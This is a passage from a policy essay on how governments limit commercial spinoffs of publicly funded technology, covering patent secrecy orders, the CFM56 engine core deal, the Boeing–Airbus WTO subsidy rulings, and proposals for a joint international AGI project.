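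The 1967 decision probably cost American companies several years, but it doesn't fully explain Urenco's lead. European research was already under way, and the US government's diffusion plants would have been hard for a new private firm to undercut. The decision may have kept some American designs from leaking, but it couldn't stop centrifuges from spreading. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist at a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan, which used the technology to make fuel for bombs.

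### How well does secrecy work?

The best statistical evidence comes from the Second World War, when the USPTO issued more than 11,000 secrecy orders, most of which ended with the war. The economist Daniel Gross studied how often later patents cited these inventions, a rough measure of how much other inventors built on them. ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2019), a think tank's summary of his study, reports that secret patents filed in 1945 received 15 percent more citations than those filed in 1940. This is probably because the later inventions were secret for months instead of years. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but the result suggests that secrecy slowed the spread of ideas.

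Secrecy orders reach only people who apply for patents, which leaves a large gap. In 1979 the director of the National Security Agency acknowledged, in a passage Nestor quotes, that an inventor who had published in academic journals would have faced "no question of a secrecy order". American law also lets inventors publish first and apply within a year, and since 2013 this grace period has covered more kinds of disclosure abroad. Nestor thinks this has made the Invention Secrecy Act less effective. Inventors who want foreign patents still have reason to file first, because many countries allow little or no grace period.

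A firm can also skip the patent application, keep its method as a trade secret, and sell the product. A firm that developed the method under a classified contract is still bound by that contract, but one that developed it privately may be free to sell. In Britain, a secrecy direction stays in force even if the inventor withdraws the patent application, according to Mondaq's *The Patent You Can Never Publish*.

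Know-how is harder to control than a document or a product. Cleared employees must keep specific secrets after they change jobs, but they can use their general skills anywhere. IBM, for example, could use its experience with SAGE to build the SABRE airline reservation system without revealing anything about air defense. A government could stop this transfer of skills only by restricting where people work next, which would make it harder to hire good engineers.

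No secrecy order on an AI invention appears to be public, but some may exist, since the published statistics don't sort orders by technology. In August 2026 the government invoked a national security privilege to defeat a lawsuit over object-identification software, according to Law360's *Gov't Defeats IP Case By Invoking State Secrets Privilege*. The case didn't involve a secrecy order, but it also left a technology owner unable to pursue a claim in court.

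Secrecy orders would probably have limited effect on AI labs, because a lab can keep its training methods and model weights as trade secrets and sell access to the model without applying for a patent. To keep models derived from government-funded projects off the market, governments would have to rely mainly on contracts, clearances and export controls.

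## On what terms was a bomber's engine core released for airliners?

Officials can release a product while withholding the knowledge of how to make it. In 1973 the US government let General Electric (GE) build an airliner engine around the core of the F101, the engine GE was developing for the Air Force's B-1 bomber. GE's partner was SNECMA, a French state-owned engine maker now called Safran Aircraft Engines. SNECMA could attach its own parts to the core and take half the revenue, but it was not allowed to learn how GE designed or made the core. Their CFM56 is the world's best-selling jet engine, according to Fortune (2023).

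### What the core does and why it was sensitive

An airliner's engine gets most of its thrust from a large fan at the front, and the core supplies the power to turn it. CFM International, GE and SNECMA's joint company, lists three parts of the F101's core: the compressor, the combustor and the high-pressure turbine. The compressor squeezes incoming air, the combustor burns fuel in it, and the hot gas spins the high-pressure turbine, which drives the compressor. The gas still has enough energy to spin a second turbine, which drives the fan.

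Engineers can use the same core in very different aircraft by changing the fan. A supersonic bomber needs a narrow engine, while an airliner saves fuel with a wide one. GE could therefore reuse a core that the Air Force had paid for. But a country that learned to make the core could also use it in fighters and bombers.

The fullest record of the government's thinking is a declassified White House file on a later engine, *Approval of an International Jet Engine Cooperative Arrangement* (Connor, 1976). In it, the Pentagon said American firms had a lead of five to seven years in techniques such as directional solidification, which lines up the crystals in a metal turbine blade so that it withstands heat better. An engine typically took five to ten years to develop, so a foreign firm that learned these techniques might not show the benefit for years.

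### The request and the refusal

According to GE's own account, *'Bowled Over With A Feather'* (Kennedy, 2019), SNECMA's managers proposed a joint engine to GE in Boston in April 1970. SNECMA made mainly military engines and, with the French government's support, wanted to enter the airliner market. GE wanted European customers and a partner to share the cost.

The US government controlled exports of jet engine technology even when a company owned it and planned only civilian uses. In 1971 it gave GE a license for a preliminary design study that excluded the B-1 core, but GE discussed the project with the French as if the license covered the core. In 1972 GE explicitly asked for permission to send SNECMA the core, along with tooling and instructions for testing, disassembling and reassembling it. President Nixon refused late that year.

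Treasury Secretary George Shultz objected that the license would give a foreign government critical technology, developed with American money, years before the F101 could enter service. The Pentagon also feared the technology would reach the Soviet Union, according to FlightGlobal.

GE and the Pentagon disagreed about whether the engine was classified. In an archive recording in Aviation Week's *Check 6 Revisits*, Jack Hope, then a White House consultant, describes a meeting there with Gerhard Neumann, the head of GE's engine business. Neumann said the F101 was unclassified. The Air Force had declassified most of the individual parts so that suppliers could make them, but it still considered the engine classified. A presidential aide asked whether he was supposed to believe Neumann or the senior Pentagon official sitting beside him, and walked out.

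Hope later took a box of engine parts to the CIA, the State Department and the White House to show officials that none of the parts was secret. This helped GE's case, but it also suggested that the real secret was how engineers made the parts and got them to work together.

### The settlement of 1973

Early in 1973 GE unofficially offered a compromise. Aviation Week credits the idea to Gus Weiss, a government economist, who suggested keeping the core as a closed unit and having SNECMA bring its parts to the United States to fit around it. GE would delay exporting the core until late 1974, take charge of assembling the engine, and run the most sensitive tests in the United States. The original plan was to send the core to France in 1973 for assembly.

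President Nixon's advisers disagreed about the offer. Peter Flanigan described their positions to him in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for International Economic Affairs*. Flanigan put the cost of developing the engine at about $350 million and doubted that any American firm would pay for it alone. A joint venture would bring trade and jobs to the United States and make an all-European engine group less likely, but it would also strengthen SNECMA as a competitor. The State Department wanted to grant the license as GE had requested. The Defense Department preferred an all-American engine and asked Nixon to postpone the decision until after his summit with the French president, Georges Pompidou.

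Flanigan recommended approval if France agreed to protect the technology, and Shultz now supported him. Pompidou had put the engine on the agenda for the summit in Reykjavik, Iceland, at the end of May. Nixon accepted the recommendation, and a directive of June 4, 1973 recorded his decision. Hope told Kennedy that Nixon "couldn't have cared less" about the engine. Relations with France were probably a stronger motive. According to the Office of the Historian's *France, 1973–1976*, Nixon also offered at the summit to help the French nuclear program, although he told Pompidou that he wanted no political concessions in return.

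GE received conditional approval on September 26, 1973, and final approval once it and the French government had met the conditions.

### Were the conditions kept?

The main condition was that GE make the core in the United States and supply it to SNECMA as a "black box", without detailed information on its design, development or production. At SNECMA's site in Villaroche, GE kept its drawings in a fenced and locked area. The first complete engine ran at GE's plant in Evendale, Ohio, on June 20, 1974, and SNECMA flight-tested one in France in early 1977.

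SNECMA still had to know the shape of the core where its own parts joined it. The black box was workable because GE could describe the outside of the core without explaining the inside. SNECMA's engineers took proposed designs for the joints to GE staff in France, who told them what to change. An engineering paper from the development period, *CFM56 Turbofan Engines*, covers the control of these joints and the program's security.

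The restriction lasted at least until 1976, when officials, worried that France would ask them to relax it, intended to refuse. GE still assembles the core for every version of the LEAP, the CFM56's successor, and ships some cores to Villaroche, according to FlightGlobal. GE has commercial reasons to keep this work, so the arrangement doesn't prove that the government's restriction still applies.

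France also had to sign a security agreement, and GE and SNECMA needed case-by-case American approval before passing protected information about the core to a third country. Nothing in Connor's file indicates that either promise had been broken by 1976.

As another condition, France promised not to seek new European tariffs on American aircraft or support other countries that did. The 1976 study in Connor's file refers to French pressure for tariffs in the past tense, which weakly suggests that France had kept its promise. The promise mattered less from 1980, when an international agreement removed import duties on civil aircraft.

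### What did General Electric agree to pay?

The government had spent about $100 million on the parts of the B-1's engine core that the airliner engine would use. Officials considered several ways to recover some of that money, and Flanigan described them to Nixon.

| Basis for repayment | Expected total, $ million |
|---|---|
| B-1 contract terms, foreign commercial sales only | 45–50 |
| Foreign and American sales together | 75–80 |
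| GE's offer of $20,000 per engine | About 80 |
| Defense Department's request | About 100, half of it before any sales |

The Defense Department wanted a larger repayment than the contract required because GE would be exporting the core three years earlier than the department usually allowed. But GE already had a valid contract, so the government couldn't force it to pay more. Officials also couldn't legally give low repayment as the reason for refusing a license. They could only make approval depend on a satisfactory agreement, and GE signed a separate contract with the department that covered both American and foreign sales.

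GE's estimate of $80 million implies sales of about 4,000 engines at $20,000 each. By June 1999 CFM had delivered 10,000, according to GE Aerospace's *CFM Marks 25th Anniversary, Delivers 10,000th Engine At 1999 Paris Air Show* (1999). Royalties on all of them would have totaled $200 million, twice what the government had spent on the core. But GE promised the royalty only for "several years", and Kennedy doesn't give the total it paid. If GE was still paying in 1992, when the Pentagon stopped charging for commercial spinoffs, it could have asked for a lower rate. American consumer prices more than doubled between 1973 and 1982, so a fixed $20,000 would have lost more than half its value before CFM sold most of its engines.

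A royalty on each engine also left the government with much of the commercial risk. If the CFM56 had failed, the government would have kept $50 million under the Defense Department's plan and received almost nothing under GE's.

### The wait for a buyer

The engine nearly failed. GE and SNECMA had launched it without an aircraft to put it on, and for years no aircraft maker or airline ordered it. In February 1977 one flew on the YC-15, an Air Force transport prototype that never went into production. The French government eventually ordered SNECMA's president, René Ravaud, to end the program, but he stalled. The partners scheduled a board meeting for April 1979 to discuss shelving the joint company.

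The first order, for new engines for Douglas's DC-8 airliners, came two weeks before that meeting and nearly six years after the Reykjavik summit. One of the airlines, United, had asked the former astronaut Neil Armstrong to assess the CFM56, and he recommended it.

In 1981 the Air Force ordered the CFM56 for its KC-135 tankers. Gaël Méheust, CFM's chief executive, told Aviation Week that he thought the company had put new engines on 544 of the four-engine aircraft, which would be 2,176 engines. The Air Force, which had paid to develop the bomber engine's core, thus became one of the main buyers of the civilian engine built around it. By 1985 CFM had also won places on the Boeing 737 and the Airbus A320. By June 1999 it had orders for more than 13,000 CFM56s, worth about $65 billion.

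GE had argued that using the core in both military and commercial engines would save the government $180 million over the life of the program. The company made this estimate while seeking the license, so it is weak evidence of the actual saving, but shared production could well have lowered the Air Force's costs.

GE might have built a similar engine without the B-1 core. Its main American rival, Pratt & Whitney, planned the similarly sized JT10D with company money and no core from a military program. Officials noted in 1976 that GE and SNECMA had a two-year lead in design work. The military core probably gave GE an earlier start and saved it money, but other firms could have supplied airlines with a similar engine.

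### Why could the core stay closed?

GE also wanted the core closed to SNECMA. It needed SNECMA's money and access to European customers but didn't expect to learn much from the company, and according to Connor's file, GE was "privately pleased" that the government had kept SNECMA out of the core. SNECMA was a small company seeking international standing, so it accepted the lesser role.

Officials could not impose the same terms on the JT10D because Pratt & Whitney's main partner, Britain's Rolls-Royce, was one of the world's three leading engine makers and would have rejected them. In July 1976 President Ford approved a license that let Rolls-Royce share in developing the core. The two firms could exchange only the design methods and manufacturing know-how they needed for their tasks, and the smaller German and Italian partners could not work on the core's design.

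The month before, some officials had warned that the companies' original proposal would spread more technology than planned. They pointed out that engineers on a team naturally share what they know, and that Pratt & Whitney would almost certainly help a partner in serious trouble. NASA thought the firms could safely exchange finished designs and hardware if Pratt & Whitney kept its advanced design methods and manufacturing techniques to itself.

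A finished engine part reveals less than the method for making it. An airline mechanic who takes a core apart can measure a turbine blade, but the measurements don't show how the maker cooled the metal. The government's rules reflected this difference. Arms export controls applied while companies were developing an engine together, but sales of finished, certified engines counted as ordinary exports under the Commerce Department.

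Product and method are harder to separate in an AI model's weights than in a jet engine core. A company that receives an engine core still needs a factory and years of practice to make another, whereas one that receives a model's weights can copy them at almost no cost, run them on its own computers and train them further, even if it doesn't know how the developer produced them. Encryption can protect the file in transit, but a computer has to decrypt the weights to use them, so keeping the customer from copying them depends on secure hardware that the customer can't break into.

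A lab that sells only access to its model avoids this problem. To do the same, GE would have had to sell thrust without delivering an engine. But a competitor can still train its own model on the answers it buys, whereas an airline learns nothing about casting turbine blades from an engine's thrust.

The United States withheld the core's design from SNECMA, but GE's engineers knew all of it and could apply what they had learned to their next engine. The CFM56 is therefore not an example of how to keep knowledge from the contractor. Labs that developed a model for a joint project would be in GE's position, so a government that wanted to limit the labs' later products would need rules on what lab staff could reuse.

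## Were NASA and Pentagon research contracts a subsidy to Boeing's airliners?

France shared in the sales of the CFM56, so it had no reason to object that the US Air Force had paid for the engine's core. But Boeing's airliners competed with those of Europe's aircraft maker, Airbus, for nearly every order, and European officials had long complained that American research budgets paid for part of Boeing's technology. In 2005 they took the complaint to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose rules let a government challenge foreign subsidies that harm its industries.

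The WTO's judges largely agreed with the Europeans about NASA and one type of Pentagon agreement, ruling that this research money was a subsidy and had helped Boeing offer its 787 airliner early enough to take orders from Airbus. They never found that the Pentagon's ordinary contracts broke the rules. By 2019, the only American measure still in breach was a state tax break.

### What counts as a subsidy

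Under the WTO's subsidy agreement, a subsidy is a financial contribution by a government that confers a benefit on a firm. The government can contribute by, for example, paying the firm, giving up tax it is owed, or providing goods or services. The firm benefits if it gets better terms than it could have had on the market. The rules apply only to subsidies that are specific to certain firms or industries, so they don't cover a tax cut for every business in the country.

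A specific subsidy is legal unless it causes harm. A complaining government has to show, for instance, that its industry lost significant sales, had to hold its prices down, or lost share in another country's market. Only subsidies that depend on exporting or on using domestic goods are illegal without proof of harm.

Suppose NASA pays an aircraft maker $100 million to study a lighter wing. If that is the market price and NASA receives all the rights to the results, NASA has bought research and the firm has gained no benefit. But if the firm keeps the patents, and a private customer would have paid only $70 million on those terms, the firm has gained a benefit of $30 million. If it then uses the wing to win an order that a foreign rival would otherwise have won, the rival's government has grounds for a complaint.

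### The agreement of 1992

Europe and the United States had tried to settle the question themselves. By March 1992, the US government had written a formal response to a European report on its support for the aircraft industry, which later became an exhibit in the WTO case. That July, the two sides signed an agreement covering European and American methods of support.

European governments mostly supported Airbus through launch aid, lending it money to develop a new airliner and collecting repayment from that airliner's sales. The agreement limited this direct support to a third of an aircraft's development cost. American support was mostly indirect, through research for NASA and the Pentagon. The agreement limited the identifiable benefit to airliners from indirect support in any year to 3 percent of the commercial sales of a country's civil aircraft industry, and to 4 percent of any one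 firm's.

The limit on indirect support was generous. A firm that sold $25 billion of airliners in a year could receive up to $1 billion in benefits. Governments could accept spinoffs whose measured benefits stayed under the limit, but the two sides never agreed on how much of a research contract had helped an airliner.

The United States withdrew from the agreement in 2004, when it brought a WTO case over Airbus. It filed on October 6 against the European Communities, the EU's predecessor in trade law, and against Germany, France, Spain and the United Kingdom (UK government, *Trade dispute DS316*, 2022). The Europeans filed against the United States at the same time, then brought a second, broader complaint, DS353, on June 27, 2005 (UK government, *Trade dispute DS353*, 2022). The second complaint led to the rulings on research.

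### Had the government bought research or paid for Boeing's?

The Europeans argued that NASA and the Pentagon had paid Boeing to develop technology and then let it keep what it needed to build airliners. NASA had also let Boeing use its facilities, equipment and employees, and the Pentagon had let it use facilities. The exhibits listed in the WTO's *United States* (2019), the final appeal report in the case, include an article from Boeing's own magazine on "The Value of Lessons Learned", several patents, and a newspaper story about how data from the B-2 stealth bomber had "wound up" in the 787 program.

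The United States replied that the agencies had bought research services. The subsidy agreement mentions government purchases of goods but not of services, so on this view the contracts fell outside it. The United States added that the agencies had received what they paid for and that NASA had published much of its research, making it available to Airbus too.

A WTO panel of three trade experts, which reported in March 2011, considered who was mainly meant to benefit from the research. It treated the Pentagon's ordinary contracts as purchases of services, because the Pentagon wanted that research for its weapons. It counted the Pentagon's "assistance instruments" as subsidies, because these agreements supported research that the firm had its own reasons to do and to which it usually contributed. The panel also counted NASA's research contracts as subsidies, even though they were classified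 as procurement under American law, because NASA does not build airliners and Boeing was the main user of the results.

The United States appealed to the Appellate Body, the WTO's highest court, which upheld the result in March 2012 but for different reasons. The judges compared the NASA contracts and the assistance instruments to joint ventures, in which both sides contribute money, staff or equipment and share the results. They found that a private investor would have wanted more of the rewards, so Boeing had received a benefit. They also set aside the panel's view that buying services could never be a subsidy, which left open whether the Pentagon's ordinary contracts were subsidies.

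| Arrangement with Boeing | 2011 panel | 2012 appeal |
|---|---|---|
| NASA contracts under eight aeronautics programs | Subsidy that harmed Airbus | Upheld, by comparison with a joint venture |
| Pentagon assistance instruments under 23 research programs | Subsidy that harmed Airbus | Upheld, by comparison with a joint venture |
| Pentagon procurement contracts | Purchase of services, so no subsidy | No final ruling |

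Overhead payments for IR&D are not among the measures the judges found to have harmed Airbus.

### From a research contract to a lost order

The panel put the value of NASA's support at $2.6 billion from 1989 to 2006, or about $144 million a year. That was well within what the 1992 agreement would have allowed a firm of Boeing's size, and too little to change the price of Boeing's airliners much. The European argument therefore concerned what Boeing could sell and when.

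The 787 was the first large airliner with a fuselage and wings made mostly of composites, carbon fibers set in resin, which are lighter than aluminum. Boeing launched it in 2004 and promised first deliveries in 2008. The panel concluded that Boeing could not have offered such an aircraft so soon without the technology and experience it had gained from publicly funded research. Airbus had only an older design, the A330, and a proposed successor based on it. Some airlines therefore chose the 787, and others could bargain for lower prices from Airbus.

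The panel found that Airbus had lost significant sales of wide-body aircraft with 200 to 300 seats and had been forced to hold down its prices. It also found a threat to Airbus's exports to Australia, Ethiopia, Iceland and Kenya. Qantas, Ethiopian Airlines, Icelandair and Kenya Airways had ordered the 787 in 2005 or 2006. The Appellate Body upheld the findings on sales and prices but reversed the finding of a threat in Ethiopia, Iceland and Kenya. The finding on Australia stood because nobody had appealed it.

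The panel had also found that tax breaks let Boeing cut its prices on several airliners, but the Appellate Body reversed the findings for aircraft with 100 to 200 seats and 300 to 400 seats. It then reviewed the evidence itself and found that tax breaks had caused Airbus to lose significant sales in only two contests, both for smaller aircraft. It is hard to prove that a firm passed on its tax savings to a particular customer. Research seems to have been easier to connect to an order, because an airline that bought a 787 was buying the technology itself.

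### Would Boeing have built the 787 anyway?

The weak point in this reasoning is that nobody could observe what Boeing would have done without NASA's research. Boeing put far more than $2.6 billion of its own money into the 787, and Japanese partners developed and built the composite wing. Most NASA research also stops well before a product. A laboratory may show that a composite panel can carry a load, but the manufacturer still has to learn to make hundreds of identical ones and persuade regulators that they are safe. The exhibits include a 1999 study of how long aeronautical technologies take to become ready for use, and statements from engineers at Boeing and Airbus, which both had billions of dollars at stake. Boeing's engineers described how the 787's technology was developed, Airbus's engineers disputed their account, and Boeing's replied.

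Airbus's record can support either side. In December 2014 it delivered its first A350, an airliner made largely of composites. This shows that a firm outside NASA's programs could build such an aircraft, which weakens the claim that Boeing needed the research. But Airbus reached that point more than three years after Boeing, as one would expect from the panel's reasoning. Airbus also had public support, so it is a poor example of a company without subsidies.

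The 787 was also late, with the first delivery in September 2011, more than three years behind schedule. Airbus lost the disputed orders before the 787 existed, because airlines believed Boeing's promised delivery date. The delay therefore doesn't refute the panel, but it makes it harder to say how many years the research had saved.

The panel only had to find that the research had brought the 787 forward enough to affect sales, which is a more modest and believable claim than that the aircraft would never have existed without it. The same could be said of IBM's core memory. Military data may have contributed less than the newspaper story suggests, since Boeing had a reason to keep it out of the 787. If the airliner had used controlled military technology, American arms export rules could have applied to every sale.

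### What did the United States change?

When the WTO adopted the rulings on March 23, 2012, the United States had six months to withdraw the subsidies or remove the harm. On September 23 it announced that it had fully complied. The EU disagreed two days later, and the case went back to a panel, which reported in June 2017.

One of the American changes was a set of patent license agreements between the government and Boeing, which altered the terms of the older NASA contracts and Pentagon assistance instruments. The panel decided that this didn't withdraw the subsidy. The United States had done nothing about its older Space Act agreements with Boeing, a type of agreement NASA also used to support SpaceX, and the panel found that it hadn't withdrawn those subsidies either.

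The panel also found that newer NASA contracts, newer Pentagon assistance instruments and a Federal Aviation Administration program for cleaner, quieter aircraft were subsidies, but said it could not estimate the amount of the subsidy for any of the three. The payments to Boeing were fairly clear, and the panel accepted an estimate of $27.99 million from 2010 to 2014 for the aviation agency's program. But the benefit can be smaller than the payment, as in the example of the lighter wing, where the payment is $100 million and the benefit only $30 million. Calculating the benefit requires knowing what a private customer would have paid.

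These subsidies were a breach only if they were still causing harm, and the two sides disagreed about how long the effect of old research lasts. Suppose public research brought the 787 forward by four years. Without it, Boeing would have launched the aircraft in 2008 and delivered the first one in 2012. An airline choosing between Boeing and Airbus in 2013 could have ordered a 787 either way, which suggests that the effect had ended. But without the research, Boeing would only just have started production, and might have had no delivery slots left for an airline that wanted its aircraft in 2015. The EU argued on appeal that the panel had ignored this effect on delivery dates. It also objected that the panel had not counted orders from the original case, some of which Boeing was still filling, as part of the harm that the United States had to remove.

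The Appellate Body issued its report on March 28, 2019, and the WTO adopted it on April 11, according to the WTO's *Dispute Settlement Reports 2019*. The Appellate Body did not add any research program to the list of breaches. The only measure left on the list was Washington State's reduced business tax rate for aerospace firms, which had saved the industry $325 million from 2013 to 2015.

### Two governments, two victories

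Both sides claimed victory at every stage. In 2012 European officials said the WTO had confirmed their complaint that Boeing had depended on government money. American officials pointed out that the panel had found little more than a quarter of the roughly $19 billion in subsidies the Europeans had alleged, and compared this with the $18 billion in subsidized financing for Airbus in their own case. In 2019, according to Third World Network, the US Trade Representative's office (USTR) announced that the appeal had confirmed the state tax break, worth about $100 million a year, as "the only WTO-inconsistent program". The EU could reply that the tax break was still in breach of WTO rules after seven years.

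The American claim is accurate about what was in breach but could mislead readers about the research. The 2017 panel found that the newer NASA, Pentagon and aviation programs were subsidies, though the EU failed to show that they were still doing enough harm.

The WTO ruled more heavily against Europe in the parallel case over Airbus. It found that launch aid had given Airbus loans on better terms than the market offered, and in 2018 it found that the Europeans had not corrected this. In October 2019 it authorized the United States to impose tariffs on $7.5 billion of European goods a year. A year later it let the EU do the same to $4 billion of American goods, and the EU imposed its tariffs that November. Since Washington State's tax break was the only American measure still in breach, the EU's tariffs were presumably a response to it and not to NASA's research. The state had already repealed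 the lower tax rate in the spring of 2020.

Most of the people who paid the tariffs had nothing to do with aircraft. The American list included cheese, and the European list included tobacco and spirits, according to Blenkinsop's Reuters report *Les États-Unis et l'Union européenne approchent de la date butoir*. Gafta's circular for grain traders, *EU-US Boeing Airbus dispute*, also lists wheat and beet pulp pellets.

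### The truce and what happened when it ran out

In March 2021 the United States and the EU suspended their tariffs for four months, and on June 15 they agreed to a five-year suspension. The American suspension for EU goods began on July 11, according to USTR's *Suspension of Action* (2021), a week after a similar one for the United Kingdom, which had left the EU. The two sides also agreed on principles for future support. Governments would finance airliners only on market terms, award research money through an open and transparent process, and make the results of research they had fully funded widely available, as far as the law allowed. Neither side would give its own manufacturer research funding that harmed the other's.

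The principle on publication is central to the 787 dispute. If everyone can use the results, a research contract still produces spillovers but gives the contractor less of a private advantage. The principle covers only research that the government funds in full, not work whose cost a firm shares, and secrecy laws override it. Engineers also gain experience that can't be published.

Katherine Tai, then the US Trade Representative, said the threat of renewed tariffs would "keep each other honest", Air Freight News reported. Some trade experts thought she had given up too much leverage and doubted that the two sides would ever settle the case. Five years later there was still no broader agreement on aircraft subsidies, and days before the truce expired neither side had decided what to do.

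The European Commission's *Reglamento de Ejecución (UE) 2026/1549 de la Comisión* (2026) then extended the suspension of the EU's tariffs from July 11, 2026, with no end date. The Commission noted that the United States had not reimposed its own tariffs, and promised to keep the suspension under review.

By then a new dispute had begun over a loan of €3 billion ($3.4 billion) to Airbus, which the European Investment Bank, the EU's lending arm, announced on June 29. It was the bank's largest ever loan to a company. The bank's vice president said it would pay for research "across both commercial aviation and the security and defense sectors", according to DW, Germany's international broadcaster. Boeing asked the US government to demand a full account of the terms, according to The Standard's *Boeing asks US to intervene over record EU loan to Airbus*. On October 26 the Trade Representative,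 Jamieson Greer, said that he still had no details and warned that the loan risked violating the truce, according to Rogelberg (2026), *The U.S. and EU could break their tariff truce*.

The bank told the German news agency dpa that it had lent on market terms and that Greer's office had not contacted it directly, according to dpa-AFX's *Verstoß gegen Einigung?*. If the terms are as the bank describes, the loan gives Airbus no benefit and is not a subsidy. If the interest rate is below the market rate, each percentage point of difference would be worth €30 million a year to Airbus. Outsiders can't tell which is true without knowing the rate. A European Commission spokesperson said that Airbus would pay interest and repay the whole loan, according to iG's mid-November report *O que está por trás do acirramento da disputa* (2026). In the same report, Inu Manak, a trade specialist at the Peterson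 Institute for International Economics, said that the United States was so far only voicing its displeasure.

The positions have almost reversed since 2005. Boeing now complains that public money for dual-use research will help a rival build its next airliner.

### When a contractor sells abroad

An agency that lets its contractor sell a spinoff usually considers taxpayers and the contractor's domestic competitors. The Boeing case shows that it also has to consider foreign governments, which have no say in the contract but can respond with tariffs on unrelated industries. The judges looked mainly at who could use the research results, on what terms, and whether a foreign rival lost sales, and gave little weight to whether the agency meant to help an exporter.

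By these questions, a contract for something the agency will use itself looks less like a subsidy than research that the agency pays for and the firm uses. A market-rate royalty on the airliners would have reduced Boeing's benefit and weakened the European case, but the Pentagon stopped charging for commercial spinoffs in 1992, the year the two sides agreed to limit indirect support. Changing the patent terms twenty years later was not enough to answer the European case.

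The remedy was slow and did little for Airbus. The European tariffs came fifteen years after the complaint, and the WTO doesn't award damages, so the money from any tariffs goes to governments. Since December 2019 the Appellate Body has also had too few members to hear appeals, so a government that loses before a panel can block the result by appealing.

Governments would have even less recourse over an AI model. The subsidy agreement covers goods such as aircraft, but a lab that sells access to a model over the internet is probably selling a service, for which the WTO has no comparable rules. A country whose AI firms lost customers to a project-derived model might impose tariffs without going to court first, or keep the model out of its market.

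## What do proposals for a joint AI project say about the labs' own sales?

Few proposals for a joint AI project settle whether a lab could sell a model it helped build. The most specific is a draft treaty by William MacAskill, which Forethought, a research organization, published in January 2026. Under the treaty, the project would own its models, and a lab could sell them only if member countries voted to let it. Other proposals leave sales to the labs, list options without choosing one, or postpone the decision.

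### Who would own the models?

The draft treaty would set up a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Forethought defines as AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people can. The project would pay contractor labs for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt, and it would own all the intellectual property, including the models. Outside countries that agreed not to train frontier models could buy access to some of the models over the internet. Members would receive profits in proportion to their investment, and the cooperating outside countries would also get a share.

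Companies could buy shares in the project and receive profits, but not votes. A contractor lab could therefore earn money from both its contract and any shares it owned. One passage in the treaty limits membership invitations to companies worth more than $1 trillion, while another allows companies and individuals in general to buy shares, so a smaller lab's position is unclear.

Decisions about which lab to hire, when to deploy a model and when to release its weights would require the same two-thirds vote as decisions about commercial rights. The United States would hold 52 percent of the shares, and the eight other founding members, including the United Kingdom, Japan and Germany, would hold 15 percent between them. The treaty would reserve 10 percent for cooperating countries and leave 23 percent for other buyers.

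On these figures, no lab could get commercial rights without American consent. Whether the United States could grant them alone depends on how the project counts votes. If every share counts toward the total, the United States and all the other founders together have 67 percent, barely enough. But if companies bought the whole 23 percent and the project left their shares out of the count because they carry no votes, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5 percent. It could then let an American lab sell a model that its allies had helped pay for.

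To prevent this, Forethought's summary of the plan also requires the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine. The treaty text omits that condition. Forethought published the plan as work in progress and doesn't currently intend to develop it further (*The International AGI Project Series*, 2026), so the omission may be a drafting slip.

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes leaving ownership with one or more corporations and encouraging investors around the world, including governments, to buy shares in them. Each corporation would choose its products, customers and prices. Its home government could still block a dangerous product or restrict exports, as the US government does with defense contractors. No group of governments would run the project, so it isn't a joint project in the sense used here, but it is the clearest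 case for letting labs sell what they build.

Convergence Analysis' *Soft Nationalization*, by Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, describes how the US government might gradually take control of AI labs without buying them. It could require a lab to name its major customers, insist on approving large contracts in advance, or make a government agency the only distributor of advanced AI. It could also claim ownership of inventions made under government contracts, cap investors' returns or take a share of profits. Cheng and Katzke don't recommend any of these options, and because they write about one government, they don't cover how several would share the proceeds. The Cairo Review's 2026 essay *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that the United States is already moving in this direction.

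Other plans take CERN, the physics laboratory that European countries jointly fund, as their model. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, wants companies and countries to pool their work on security, then on safety, and finally on more capable models. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, he calls the commercialization of the results a key question but deliberately leaves it open, explaining that he "ran out of steam" after about 10,000 words. The companies that produced the technology might sell it, or the project might release it freely for anyone to use or sell.

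*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) proposes a European public laboratory that would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over its first three years. Governments and private partners would provide most of the money, and the laboratory would earn some by licensing technology and renting out computing capacity. The seven-country laboratory EFAI has not yet settled its license terms.

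### What could a lab sell outside the project?

A contractor lab would probably have other models to sell. Under the draft treaty, member countries would need the project's approval for any training run above 10^27 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The project would also check that the new model couldn't do much to automate AI research. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) gives the size of the largest run so far as 10^26 operations, a tenth of that limit. The project could change the limit as methods improve. For example, a new technique might let developers use 10^26 operations to get results that once took 10^27.

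A lab could therefore keep selling smaller models freely but would need permission to sell larger ones. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* argues that only the most dangerous work should be reserved for the project. Labs would have to stay out of large training runs only if the runs aimed at automating AI research or at something potentially catastrophic, such as designing new pathogens. They could still make large profits from, say, a model for cancer screening or forecasting. Governments could also promise in advance to buy useful models from private labs.

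The two kinds of model are hard to separate. A model that writes good software for a bank can probably also write some of the software for AI research. Forethought acknowledges that customers might retrain a permitted model to do prohibited things, and suggests placing the project's supervisors inside the few companies that can afford such large training runs.

In Belfield's plan, a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies would begin with a pilot, increase investment gradually and take in the remaining projects later. Labs that hadn't yet joined would presumably keep selling their own models.

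The draft treaty has no rule on what a contractor's staff may reuse. The project would own "the intellectual property of work done by" the project, but a lab would bring its own training methods and improve them with project funding. The treaty doesn't specify who would own the improvements, or whether the lab could use them in a smaller model of its own. By the definition used here, that smaller model would be project-derived even if the project's weights never left its data centers. SAGE's engineers similarly took their skills into IBM's commercial work. For security, Brundage proposes testing the division of the project's technical secrets among separate teams. This would limit what any one person could take away, and also what a lab could reuse.

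### What did Intelsat's contractors and members get?

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) bases its plan on Intelsat, the international organization that built the first global network of communications satellites. According to the paper, the US government wanted a quick success in the space race and a network that reached developing countries, and it expected that AT&T would otherwise build a private system mainly for rich countries. In 1962 Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), a private company. Telephone and telegraph companies held half its shares and the public held the other half, and the president appointed three of its 15 directors.

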